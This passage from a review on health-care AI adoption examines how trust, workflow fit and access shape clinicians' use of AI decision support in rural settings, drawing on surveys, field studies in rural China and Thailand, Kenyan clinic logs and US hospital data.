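The prediction for any one clinician is rough. The equation leaves 40% of the variation in intention unexplained, so its typical error is about 0.63 standard deviations, which is larger than the predicted shortfall. If the errors are normally distributed, about one in five clinicians with these ratings would still have an above-average intention.

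The equation describes how intention differs between clinicians with different levels of trust, and it is based mostly on surveys that questioned each person once. It therefore does not show that raising this clinician's trust by half a standard deviation would raise her intention by 0.21. Some clinicians may say they trust AI because they have already decided to use it. Others may give high ratings for both trust and intention because they like new technology. In either case, a campaign to increase trust could leave intention unchanged.

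*Factors influencing medical students' adoption of AI educational agents* (2025) treats trust as a cause of perceived usefulness, while other studies assume the reverse. A single survey cannot show which is right, because trust and perceived usefulness would be correlated either way.

An intervention would also probably change several beliefs at once. A training course might make a program seem easier to use, more useful and more trustworthy, but it might also reduce clinicians' trust by teaching them about the program's errors. To measure the course's effect, researchers would need to compare clinicians who took it with similar clinicians who did not.

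### Surveys since the meta-analysis

Cicin and Gürkan (2026) surveyed 414 physicians in Türkiye for *How physicians embrace AI*. They added trust to a model combining TAM with the theory of planned behaviour, and entered trust and attitude into the same equation, which Dingel and colleagues did not do.

Planned behaviour predicted intention best, with a weight of 0.60, followed by TAM with 0.40 and trust with 0.19. Nearly all of planned behaviour's advantage came from the physicians' attitude toward using AI. With each belief entered separately, attitude had a weight of 0.54 and trust 0.14, while the direct effects of subjective norm and perceived control were close to zero.

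This result favours the attitude term that Davis later dropped from TAM, but attitude may predict intention so well partly because the questions about each are similar. People who say that using AI is a good idea are likely to say that they intend to use it. The researchers tested whether their questions distinguished attitude from intention, using a measure on which values near 1 mean that the two are indistinguishable. The result was 0.858, slightly above the limit of 0.85 that they had set.

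The survey also tested whether trust is a mediator, meaning that other beliefs affect intention by changing trust. The abstract reports full mediation, which would leave no direct effect, but the detailed results show a much smaller role for trust. The direct effect of usefulness on intention was 0.284, while its effect through trust was 0.171 × 0.141, or 0.024, about 8% of the total. For planned behaviour as a whole, about 14% of the effect passed through trust. For TAM as a whole, mediation was not significant.

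These physicians answered in mid-2023, and 71% of them said that their institutions did not use AI. The questionnaire did not define AI, so a radiologist may have been thinking of image analysis and a colleague of a chatbot. Only 19 of the 414 were general practitioners, compared with 90 professors, so the results are weak evidence about rural primary care.

In some other surveys, trust matters even less. *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* (2026) gives it a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.51 for awareness and knowledge of AI and 0.23 for performance expectancy. In the Gansu study, initial trust averaged 4.11 out of 5 among people who intended to use AI decision support and 4.06 among those who did not. If nearly everyone trusts a technology to the same degree, trust cannot explain why some intend to use it and others do not.

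The importance of trust therefore depends on the respondents and on what else the researchers measure. Trust's weight of 0.42 may include some of the effect of attitude and awareness, because the meta-analysis's equation left them out.

### Trust in the people behind the tool

The trust scales in these surveys mostly measure trust in the software. Chan and colleagues, who reviewed 32 studies of AI in primary care, argue that trust there is fundamentally relational, meaning it depends on relationships between people as well as on the tool's performance. Clinicians wanted to know whether they could explain a recommendation to the patient and who would be responsible if it was wrong. They trusted AI more when they kept authority over the decision. Patients' trust in AI depended on their trust in their own doctor.

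In a village where one nurse sees the same families for years, patients may accept AI advice because they trust her. A serious mistake could then damage their trust in her as well as in the software, so she may have good reason to be cautious even with a program she considers accurate.

The Norwegian survey suggests that trust in a system depends partly on who is behind it. Dunker and colleagues questioned 64 staff and 129 patients about AI in clinical neurophysiology, the testing of nerve and brain function. Among staff, 78% trusted public health services to store health data securely and use them responsibly to train AI, but 8% trusted commercial suppliers. The figures for patients were 86% and 11%. About half of each group said they would trust a system more if it came from Norway. None of these questions concerned how well a system performed.

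The evidence for relational trust is weaker than the evidence for trust in software. Chan and colleagues did not assess the quality of the 32 studies they reviewed. Nearly half were purely qualitative, and 20 came from North America. The review also provides no scale for measuring relational trust, so its importance compared with usefulness or technical support is unknown.

### Whether more trust is better

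The main objection to adding trust to acceptance models is that the models treat more trust as better, however good the system is. In the equation above, each extra standard deviation of trust adds 0.42 to intention, whether the program is right 95% of the time or 60%. A clinician who believes that AI is completely accurate would count as an ideal user. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, a review of 27 studies by Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, points out that trust is valuable only when the system is reliable, and that misplaced trust can endanger lives.

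The best reply is that these models predict whether clinicians intend to use a program, not whether they should. Clinicians who trust a bad program are probably more willing to use it, so a model that predicted otherwise would be wrong. Trust also helps when the program is good, because clinicians who distrust it may ignore advice that would have helped their patients. Trust that develops through use can come to match a program's reliability if clinicians learn how their cases turned out.

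This reply defends the models but not some of the advice that researchers base on them. Cicin and Gürkan recommend strategies to increase physicians' trust so that more of them adopt AI. Dingel and colleagues are more careful. They suggest that strengthening clinicians' belief in a system's performance and trustworthiness may increase their intention to use it, but they also warn institutions to prevent staff from mistaking a poor system for a good one.

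To follow that warning, a hospital needs evidence of how well its system performs on its own patients. The Vietnamese and Turkish surveys could not provide this evidence because their questions were about AI in general, not a specific product.

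## Workflow fit and the conditions of rural work

Workflow fit is how well a system's demands for time, data and action match the work as people actually do it. A clinician can answer questions about AI in general without picturing a particular program or clinic, but once she has a specific product to use, it also matters whether it suits her job.

### Fit and ease of use

Goodhue and Thompson (1995), in *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, argued that a technology improves people's performance only if they use it and it fits their tasks. Task-technology fit is the degree to which a technology helps a person do the tasks in their job. It depends on the task, the technology and the person. Data from over 600 people in two companies moderately supported the model.

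Task-technology fit theory takes performance as its final outcome, rather than use as TAM does, so it does not treat more use as better. In *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of clinicians and AI advice. They point out that efforts aimed only at increasing use could make performance worse, for instance if clinicians then accept wrong predictions.

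Ease of use is how little effort a system takes to operate, and fit is how well it helps with the job. A program that gives a nurse a list of recommended scans in one tap is easy to use, but it fits her work poorly if her clinic has no scanner. A dosing calculator with a clumsy menu could fit her work well if she treats children all day.

The same output can also fit one task and not another. In the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians found risk percentages helpful for deciding which patient to see first, but often did not know what to do with the number for an individual patient. One hospital replaced its percentages with three risk levels soon after introducing the system, and its clinicians found these easier to act on.

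TAM has no term for this. In its equation for perceived usefulness, each X describes a feature of the system, and nothing describes the place where people use it. Fit could enter the equation as a second set of terms:

$$PU = \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i X_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i X_i Z_i + c \cdot PEOU + \varepsilon$$

Z is 1 if the workplace has what feature i needs and 0 if it does not, and g is the usefulness the feature gains when Z is 1. Suppose the feature is advice on CT scans, with b = −0.1 for the time it takes to read and g = 0.5. The feature adds 0.4 to perceived usefulness in a hospital with a scanner and subtracts 0.1 in a clinic without one. A study that left out Z and surveyed only hospitals with scanners would estimate the effect at 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that clinicians in the clinic would also find the feature useful.

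### A survey that measured fit

In *Investigating Clinicians' Intentions and Influencing Factors*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combined task-technology fit with TAM and added perceived risk. They surveyed 247 clinicians at three large Shanghai hospitals between December 2023 and March 2024. The model explained 65.8% of the variation in clinicians' intention to use diagnostic decision support.

| From | To | Weight |
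|---|---|---|
| Task characteristics | Fit | 0.168 |
| Technology characteristics | Fit | 0.749 |
| Fit | Performance expectancy | 0.508 |
| Fit | Perceived ease of use | 0.692 |
| Fit | Perceived risk | −0.281 |
| Perceived ease of use | Perceived risk | −0.377 |
| Perceived risk | Performance expectancy | −0.308 |
| Performance expectancy | Intention | 0.228 |
| Perceived risk | Intention | −0.579 |
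| Perceived ease of use | Intention | 0.108 (not significant) |

The model has no direct path from fit to intention, so its effect has to pass through the other beliefs. Leaving out the path that was not significant, the effect is:

$$\text{Fit} \to \text{risk} = -0.281 + 0.692 \times (-0.377) = -0.542$$

$$\text{Fit} \to \text{performance expectancy} = 0.508 + (-0.542) \times (-0.308) = 0.675$$

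$$\text{Fit} \to \text{intention} = 0.675 \times 0.228 + (-0.542) \times (-0.579) = 0.47$$

Clinicians who rated fit one standard deviation higher would score about half a standard deviation higher on intention. Roughly two thirds of that difference comes from the direct effect of perceived risk on intention, because clinicians who thought the system suited their work also thought it less risky.

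Perceived risk correlated far more strongly with intention in the Shanghai survey (−0.77) than in the 2024 meta-analysis (−0.21). One possible reason is that the survey did not measure trust, so its risk score may partly reflect distrust. The weak direct effect of ease of use is less surprising, because 57% of the respondents had used the system for at least a year, and ease of use tends to matter less with experience.

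The survey defines fit, its central concept, as a clinician's belief that using the system would enhance job performance, which is almost exactly how Davis defined perceived usefulness. If the questions followed that definition, the path from fit to performance expectancy partly links two measures of the same belief. The two scores correlated at 0.675, so respondents did not treat the concepts as identical, but the survey is weak evidence that fit is a separate cause.

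It also covers only well-equipped city hospitals, where Z in the equation above would nearly always be 1. Researchers had to go to smaller clinics to see what happens where Z is often 0.

### "Brilliant Doctor" in Pinggu

In early 2019, all 18 clinics in Pinggu, a rural area of Beijing, received an AI program named Brilliant Doctor. About six months later, Wang, Wang and colleagues, who had no ties to its developer, asked the clinics for permission to study it, and six agreed. The researchers observed work there for ten days and interviewed 22 clinicians for *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (2021).

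Brilliant Doctor opened in a window beside the patient's electronic record. As the doctor typed symptoms, it listed three possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each, and suggested tests and drugs. In one example, it gave a 54% chance of a heart attack and a 3% chance of gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining. The doctor could also use a click-through mode, which presented about 50 screening questions and then filled in the record.

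The click-through mode took at least ten minutes per patient, but visits lasted two to four minutes. A doctor in these clinics typically saw 75 patients a day, so using the mode for everyone would have taken at least twelve and a half hours. Doctors typed while patients talked and had usually decided on a diagnosis by the time they finished typing. They also answered questions from other patients who had crowded into the room. The clinics had too few nurses to take temperatures and histories beforehand.

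Most visits did not require diagnostic advice. The clinicians estimated that 80% of patients came for a repeat prescription or for a referral, which insurance rules required before a hospital visit. For these patients, doctors filled in the record from a saved template. Brilliant Doctor would have prompted them for a medical history before a routine refill of blood pressure tablets.

When a patient did have a new problem, the program often recommended something the clinic could not provide. The clinics could do blood tests, urine tests and ECGs, but none had a CT scanner. One doctor described an older man with a history of bronchitis who had become short of breath after the flu. Brilliant Doctor could recommend the right scan, but the doctor already knew the man needed to go to a hospital for it.

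The clinics could not stock certain medicines, and the program had no link to the pharmacy, so doctors kept handwritten lists of the week's stock. The program had no link to the laboratory system either, so its suggestions did not reflect test results. It also did not cover traditional Chinese medicine, which four of the 22 clinicians practised, and was of little use to surgeons treating wounds and fractures.

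The clinicians had to work this out for themselves. One said nobody had provided any training or even written instructions, and some did not know about features that might have helped them.

The doctors also had objections that better equipment would not have removed. The program warned against some drugs without explaining why, so doctors had to spend time judging whether the warning mattered. One doctor asked who would be responsible if the AI's prescription harmed a patient. He said his patients forgave his mistakes because they knew him, but he expected them to complain about a machine's. He also said the system seemed "designed to replace doctors." Its click-through mode made doctors follow its order of reasoning and ask questions they considered pointless, such as whether the patient was married.

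Yet almost all the clinicians were positive about AI decision support and its future. They rarely saw unusual diseases, and the list of diagnoses reminded them of possibilities they might have missed. Several compared the list with their own diagnosis and looked into the case further if the two differed. They also valued warnings about drugs that should not be combined, and some studied similar cases from leading hospitals even when they had no patient to see.

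The drug search was popular because it was quicker than the spreadsheets, wall notes and calls to the pharmacy that doctors had previously relied on. It required no patient history or link to another system, and it answered a question that came up during ordinary visits.

Wang and colleagues conclude that clinicians rarely used the system, although some of them said they searched for drugs "very often". Both can be true if the conclusion refers mainly to diagnostic advice. But the study reports no computer logs, so it cannot show how often anyone used either feature. The six clinics that agreed to take part may also have differed from the twelve that did not.

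### Where the complaints belong

Many of the complaints from Pinggu match a predictor in UTAUT, or one that researchers have added to it.

| Complaint | Closest predictor |
|---|---|
| The window covered the Save and Exit buttons, and some features were hard to find | Effort expectancy |
| The program suggested unavailable tests and drugs and left out whole branches of medicine | Performance expectancy |
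| Staff had no training, and the program had no link to the laboratory or pharmacy | Facilitating conditions |
| Warnings came without reasons, and the top diagnosis was not always right | Trust |
| Responsibility for a harmful prescription was unclear | Perceived risk |
| Visits lasted two to four minutes | None |
| Most patients needed a refill or a referral | None |
| The program dictated the order of the doctor's reasoning | None |

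Social influence is missing from the table because the study reports no complaint about pressure from managers or colleagues.

A low score for performance expectancy in UTAUT could reflect either poor diagnosis by the program or a workday of short visits and refills, since a doctor with no time for a program will probably rate it as less useful. The two problems need different remedies, because a more accurate algorithm does not help a patient who only needs more tablets.

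The theory of planned behaviour accounts better for the effect of a crowded waiting room, because its control term covers a person's circumstances. However, that term does not distinguish a doctor who has too many patients from one who has too little training.

Professional autonomy, meaning clinicians' freedom to use their own judgement, is harder to fit into TAM or UTAUT because neither model measures it. A doctor may find the click-through mode easy, trust its result and still resent being led through 50 questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that this resentment can reduce the intention to use a program.

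Chinese rules also limited the usefulness of the Brilliant Doctor program, because doctors in these clinics could diagnose only certain conditions. If they suspected hypertension, they had to record high blood pressure and refer the patient for further examination. They had no authority to enter a diagnosis of hypertension, even when the program had correctly suggested it.

### From missing data to justified doubt

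Poor fit can also make the advice itself worse. In Pinggu this could have happened in four steps:

1. A doctor with three minutes per patient enters the main symptom and leaves out most of the history. Test results stay in a separate system.
2. The program has to choose between many diseases that share the symptom, so its suggestions are less accurate and its confidence scores are low.
3. The doctor sees a wrong or vague suggestion and doubts the next one.
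4. Because she expects little from the program, she has even less reason to spend time entering a full history.

Her doubt in the third step is justified, even if the same program performs well in a hospital that gives it complete records, because she is judging the advice her clinic gets.

The clinicians' accounts support parts of this chain. One said that recommendations based on symptoms alone were often inaccurate, and others were put off by confidence scores as low as 30%. But nobody measured the program's accuracy in Pinggu. Wang and colleagues say that missing data may have caused the poor suggestions, and they acknowledge that the algorithm may not have been the best available. A weak algorithm would have produced the same complaints. Researchers could have told the two explanations apart by entering complete records for a sample of patients and checking whether the advice improved.

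Clinicians elsewhere have the same concern. In several studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, including the Pinggu study, clinicians doubted AI because it lacked information they had themselves, such as how a patient looked. Others worried about wrong data, and one gave the example of a recorded temperature of 20 degrees, which the AI would flag as an emergency.

However, Parsons and colleagues argue that a prediction can be accurate without the full context, and that training may help clinicians recognise this. Whether a clinician's doubt is reasonable therefore depends on how well the program performs with the data her clinic can supply, but she can rarely measure this performance.

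### Eye screening in Thailand

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) show that poor inputs can hamper a program with a strong algorithm. They observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics who used a Google system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, from photographs of the retina.

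Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and a result could take up to ten weeks. Most nurses could recognise an abnormal image but could not tell how severe the disease was. The AI could in principle return a result within ten minutes, with accuracy above 90%.

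To protect that accuracy, the system rejected photographs that were not clear enough. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures.

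The system also had to upload each photograph over the internet, and the connection was slow in several clinics. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that staff could screen only ten in the first two hours.

Rejecting an unclear image makes medical sense because the blur may hide disease, but the burden on patients depends on where they are. Someone in a hospital with an eye department may only have to walk down a corridor, whereas a rural patient may lose a day's pay. In Pinggu, poor workflow fit mainly took up the doctors' time, and they could minimise the window. In Thailand, much of the burden fell on patients, who did not have that option.

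In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the researchers changed the referral rule during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, so a blurred photograph no longer led to an automatic referral. This reduced unnecessary travel without changing the algorithm.

Beede and colleagues also report that some doctors dismissed nurses' readings of the images, and that nurses hoped to use the AI's results as proof. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. Neither TAM nor UTAUT clearly accounts for this motive, although a nurse might express it by rating the system as useful.

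The system remained accurate in practice. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covers 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme between 2018 and 2020, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, including those with unusable images or poor vision. Readers could not have learned about the uploads or the wasted journeys from the accuracy figure alone.

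### Newer systems

Both field studies predate the use of language models in clinics. Brilliant Doctor needed its data in a form it could process, whereas a language model can read the notes a clinician writes anyway. This removes one reason for a 50-question form but does not provide missing test results or lengthen visits.

The best evidence on language models comes from Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed logs from 258,106 visits in 2024, when clinicians still had to request advice from AI Consult. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. These logs are much better evidence of uptake than the interviews in Pinggu because they do not rely on memory.

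Some of these clinicians complained early on that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a version of no more than one paragraph. This version accounted for 61% of all requests over the period, compared with 15% for the most detailed one. Clinicians also tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar, much as the doctors in Pinggu did with refills. This habit carries a risk because a clinician can be wrong about which cases are familiar.

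When Penda redesigned the tool to check notes automatically, much of the work concerned timing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that developers first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. The developers instead ran the check when a clinician finished a section of the notes. They also chose a faster model over slower ones that reasoned better, because late advice was of little use.

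In the redesign, AI Consult showed a red alert if a clinician left out vital signs such as temperature, and the clinician had to acknowledge it. At first it did the same for gaps in the patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed how clinicians took notes too drastically. Penda therefore relaxed the rule and accepted less complete data so that clinicians would not learn to ignore the tool.

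Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the language model, then compared clinicians with and without the new version over 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Penda and OpenAI attribute the improvement to the model, its fit with the workflow and Penda's efforts to encourage use. But they compared the tool with no tool, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from fit.

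Penda also had advantages that a village clinic may lack, including its own technical team and a record system whose supplier helped build the tool. Such integration is still unusual. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), a systematic review, found that most of the systems it covered were not integrated with the clinic's other software and created extra work, such as manual data entry. Mu and colleagues cite evidence that problems exchanging data between systems affect more than half of AI projects in health care. *AI and Primary Care* (2025), a review of a wider range of tools, reports that clinicians more readily adopted those designed around routine work.

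Conditions in the ePOCT+ trial in Rwanda were closer to those in Pinggu. The researchers changed the health centres to fit the software by supplying the tests that the algorithm called for, so a health ministry that buys only the software should not expect the same result.

A recent project in Beijing had more trouble with the hospital's systems than with the AI. In *Integrated Implementation Strategies to Promote the Use of AI-Assisted Diagnostic Software*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2026) report introducing a program at a mid-level hospital to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Staff used it on 85.6% of chest CT scans, and 22 of the 25 patients who qualified for referral completed the referral. But only 28% of referral records were complete, and the referring doctors made little use of the diagnoses that came back. The researchers blame poor links between the hospital's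 systems and a continued reliance on manual entry. Doctors in Pinggu had made similar complaints seven years earlier.

This hospital was in the city. The researchers had looked for a site with the necessary scanner and technical support, and most community health centres in China lacked adequate imaging equipment.

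## Do rural clinicians distrust AI advice?

Suppose a health authority buys a diagnostic program for its clinics, and a year later one village's usage log is empty. The staff there may distrust the program, but the log would also be empty if the program had never run on the clinic's computer, if nobody had told the staff about it, or if they trusted it but had no time to open it.

### Distrust, non-use, lack of access and lack of awareness

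Non-use means that a clinician does not consult the software, whatever the reason. She lacks access if the software is missing from her workplace or does not run there. She lacks awareness if she could use it but does not know that it exists or what it does. She distrusts it if she could use it and knows what it does, but doubts that its advice would help her patients.

| Why the log is empty | Software runs at the clinic | Clinician knows about it | Clinician expects good advice | What would change use |
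|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of access | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Installing it, with a connection and support |
| Lack of awareness | Yes | No | No opinion yet | Telling staff about it and training them |
| Distrust | Yes | Yes | No | Evidence that it works, or a better program |
| Non-use despite trust | Yes | Yes | Yes | More time, or a program that takes less of it |

These conditions can overlap. A doctor whose hospital has no AI may also be sure she would ignore it. A clinician who distrusts a program may still use it heavily if her employer requires it.

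### The argument from low use

A common argument about rural care runs as follows:

1. Rural clinicians use AI advice less than urban clinicians do.
2. Their lower use shows that they trust it less.
3. They trust it less because they find it less useful and harder to use.
4. Therefore, making AI advice seem more useful and easier to use will close the gap.

The technology acceptance model (TAM) explains use by beliefs about usefulness and ease of use, but Davis built it for people who already had a system. It therefore does not imply that every difference in use comes from a difference in beliefs, so it supports this argument less than it appears to.

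### Do rural clinicians use AI advice less?

In the United States, rural hospitals are less likely to have AI. The government data brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports how many hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records. Predictive AI here means statistical or machine learning models that classify patients or give them a risk score.

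| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI in 2023 | Used predictive AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 48% | 56% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Critical access | 46% | 50% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 80% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Part of a hospital system | 81% | 86% |
| Customer of the leading record vendor | 87% | 90% |
| Customer of another vendor | 48% | 50% |

Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds and are at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

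These figures describe hospitals rather than individual clinicians. About half of the hospitals surveyed replied, and the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems answered for it. A hospital counted as a user if it had at least one model, even one that predicts missed appointments. The survey therefore does not measure how often rural doctors read risk scores or whether they act on them.

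It does suggest where the rural gap comes from, because the difference between independent hospitals and those in a system is about twice as large as the difference between rural and urban ones. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) separated these influences in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, using data from the same surveys. Machine learning was in the record systems of 83.8% of metropolitan hospitals and 61.3% of others, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. Among hospitals alike in size, ownership, system membership, record vendor and several other traits, the gap fell to 4.3 points. Hospitals in a system were 26.8 points more likely to have machine learning than similar independent ones.

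The remaining gap did not appear in the 2025 survey. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) covers 2,203 hospitals. After a similar adjustment, urban hospitals were 0.2 percentage points less likely than rural ones to have predictive AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 points less likely to 3.7 points more likely.

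The adjusted comparison shows that a rural hospital is about as likely to have AI as an urban one with the same size, finances, owner and software supplier. Rural patients are still worse off, because rural hospitals are more often small and independent, and the adjustment removes these disadvantages from the comparison.

Clinicians' distrust could still matter if it is a reason some hospitals don't buy AI. The surveys cannot rule this out because clinicians were not surveyed. But distrust is a poor explanation for the 40-point gap between customers of different record vendors. Hospitals choose a record system for many reasons, and staff at hospitals that use the leading vendor are unlikely to trust AI so much more than staff elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that many hospitals get AI with their record system. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record vendor.

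Richwine and colleagues found generative AI in 77% of hospitals in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. After adjustment, critical access hospitals were 8.2 percentage points less likely than others to have predictive AI, but only 3.1 points less likely to have generative AI, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. If remote hospitals distrusted AI in general, they should have been clearly less likely to have either kind. This is weak evidence against general distrust, however, because the two estimates may differ by chance and the most common generative tool writes up consultations and gives no advice.

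### Does less use mean less trust?

Low use of AI advice does not by itself show that rural clinicians distrust it. Distrust can reduce use, but so can a lack of access or awareness. Researchers have to ask rural clinicians to learn whether they trust AI less.

Perez, Wajahat and colleagues (2025), in *Awareness and Perspectives on the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, surveyed family physicians in Alberta, Canada, between October 2022 and February 2023. The province had more than 5,400 family physicians, of whom 46 gave usable answers, 17 of them rural and 29 urban. Two of the rural doctors and four of the urban ones said they currently used AI tools, so the rates of reported use were similar.

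Among the rural doctors, 59% said they would probably trust AI in their practice, compared with 48% of the urban doctors. Rural doctors were also more comfortable with AI that monitors whether patients keep to their treatment (65% vs 38%) and AI that analyses records to guide care between visits (88% vs 72%). The two groups answered most other questions similarly. Just over a third of each would accept AI help with a diagnosis under close supervision, but no rural doctor was comfortable with AI diagnosing patients independently.

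The sample is too small to show much. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust runs from about 19 points lower among rural doctors to about 40 points higher. Perez and colleagues also made 30 comparisons between rural and urban doctors. Even if the groups did not differ, one or two comparisons would probably be statistically significant by chance, and two were.

Gender could explain the difference in trust between rural and urban doctors. Men made up 65% of the rural doctors and 38% of the urban ones, and 68% of the men said they would probably trust AI, compared with 38% of the women. If trust depended on gender alone, 57% of the rural doctors and 49% of the urban ones would have said this, which is close to the actual figures.

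A better test would compare rural and urban clinicians who have the same tools. The US Veterans Health Administration comes close because it is a single national health system with fairly even access to technology. Vimalananda's *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care* reports an October 2025 survey of 170 of its primary care clinicians, 53 of them in rural areas. Two thirds of the 170 already used AI, and 71% were more enthusiastic than apprehensive about it. Their attitude did not vary with rural location. However, the rural comparison was exploratory, and only 17% of the clinicians who received the survey replied, so it may overrepresent enthusiasts.

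The clearest case of low use without distrust comes from Gansu. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 166 hospital staff and medical students in January 2024 to learn why hospitals in western China use AI decision support less than those in the wealthier east. The survey covered seven factors, including usefulness, ease of use, trust and risk. Few respondents had worked with such a system, but 133 (80%) intended to use one.

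None of the seven factors differed significantly between people who intended to use AI and people who did not. In an equation that included all the factors, only social influence was significant. Each extra point on its five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that a person intended to use AI (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.8 times).

Interviews with 16 people at a teaching hospital in the provincial capital suggested why the other factors explained so little. Most of the practitioners knew about AI decision support from the internet and other outside sources, because the hospital had done little to introduce it. Medical students heard about it in class but never saw it work. Doctors said they would quickly start using the technology if the hospital provided it and their colleagues used it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that use was low because administrators had not acquired the technology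 or trained people to use it.

This is close to what UTAUT predicts when people intend to use a system but lack the conditions for using it. Most of the clinicians in Gansu did not have the system, so their answers about its usefulness and risks were largely guesses.

The study's statistics are fragile. The equation had eight predictors, but only 33 people in the study did not intend to use AI. That is about four per predictor, and a common rule of thumb is at least ten. One of the predictors was intention, which the article also describes as the outcome. Initial trust had a negative weight, which would mean that, among people whose other ratings were equal, those with more trust were less likely to intend to use AI. That result was not significant, but it is implausible enough to suggest that the equation is unstable.

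The sample was also mostly urban, since three of the four hospitals were large ones that dominate health care in the provincial capital. Zhu and colleagues argue that the capital is a best case because it has the province's better-equipped hospitals. If its doctors have barely encountered AI decision support, doctors in remote counties probably have not either, but the study did not check. The finding that the hospital had hardly introduced the technology comes from the interviews and does not depend on the equation.

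### Does low trust come from low usefulness?

Clinicians who distrust AI may still find it useful and not hard to use. In Gansu, people who did not intend to use AI rated its usefulness at 4.16 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.25 from people who did. None of the interviewees worried about learning to operate it. They said that doctors use complex instruments every day and master new ones as part of the job. In the Vietnamese survey of medical students, expected usefulness also made no significant difference to trust.

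A study in rural India found that health workers trusted AI too much, whereas the argument from low use also assumes that rural health workers trust it too little. *It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) reports telephone interviews with 21 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh, village women with basic medical training who visit families at home. Before the interview, each watched a short video in which a health worker points a phone at a sick baby and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia. The video mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes.

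None of the women knew what AI was, yet 17 of them said they would trust the app. Six said they would defer to it if it contradicted their own diagnosis. Some assumed that an app that could recognise pneumonia could also diagnose other conditions, including cancer.

The women did not trust the app completely. They generally believed they would notice if it made a mistake, and many planned to run it again until it gave the diagnosis they thought was right. This is a poor safeguard, because repeating the test until it gives the expected result will not correct a worker who is wrong.

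In a second study, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave 35 community health workers in the same state a mock app for jaundice in newborns. The women photographed a yellow doll, and the app displayed a result that the researchers had chosen in advance. It also showed pictures of the baby with colours marking the areas that had supposedly led to the result.

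Many of the women treated the app like a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor. "A machine can never be wrong," one said. When the pictures contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they doubted their own knowledge rather than the app. Most could not follow the explanations, but they trusted the app even more because it provided them.

These women trusted the app because it was a machine, before they had any evidence that it worked, and they expected a great deal from it. Convincing them that it was more useful would probably add to trust that was already too high.

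Neither study shows how the women would use AI advice when treating a sick child, since they were responding to a video and a mock-up. They may also have wanted to please the interviewers, whom a local organisation had introduced. But the contrast with Alberta, where no rural doctor would let AI diagnose independently, is a reason not to treat "rural clinicians" as one group. A physician with years of training may trust a program too little, while a health worker with a few weeks of training may trust the same program too much.

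### What more trust could achieve

Greater trust can increase use only among clinicians who have the software and know about it. The share of clinicians who use it is:

$$P(\text{use}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{aware} \mid \text{access}) \times P(\text{willing} \mid \text{access and aware})$$

For a rough illustration, suppose that 56% of rural clinicians and 81% of urban clinicians have access, matching the US hospital figures for 2024. Suppose also that in both places 80% of those with access know about the software, and 70% of those who know about it are willing to use it. Then:

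$$\text{Rural: } 0.56 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.31$$

$$\text{Urban: } 0.81 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.45$$

Use therefore differs by 14 points between groups with identical attitudes. If a campaign made every rural clinician who knew about the software willing to use it, rural use would rise to 0.56 × 0.8, or 44.8%, still slightly below the urban rate of 45.4%. Giving rural clinicians the same access as urban ones would close the gap even if attitudes stayed the same.

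Doctors may become more aware of AI software and more willing to use it once it arrives in their clinics, as the Gansu doctors expected. But they can also have access to it and use it little, as in Pinggu, where doctors had Brilliant Doctor on their screens but little time for its diagnostic advice.

### Patients' distrust

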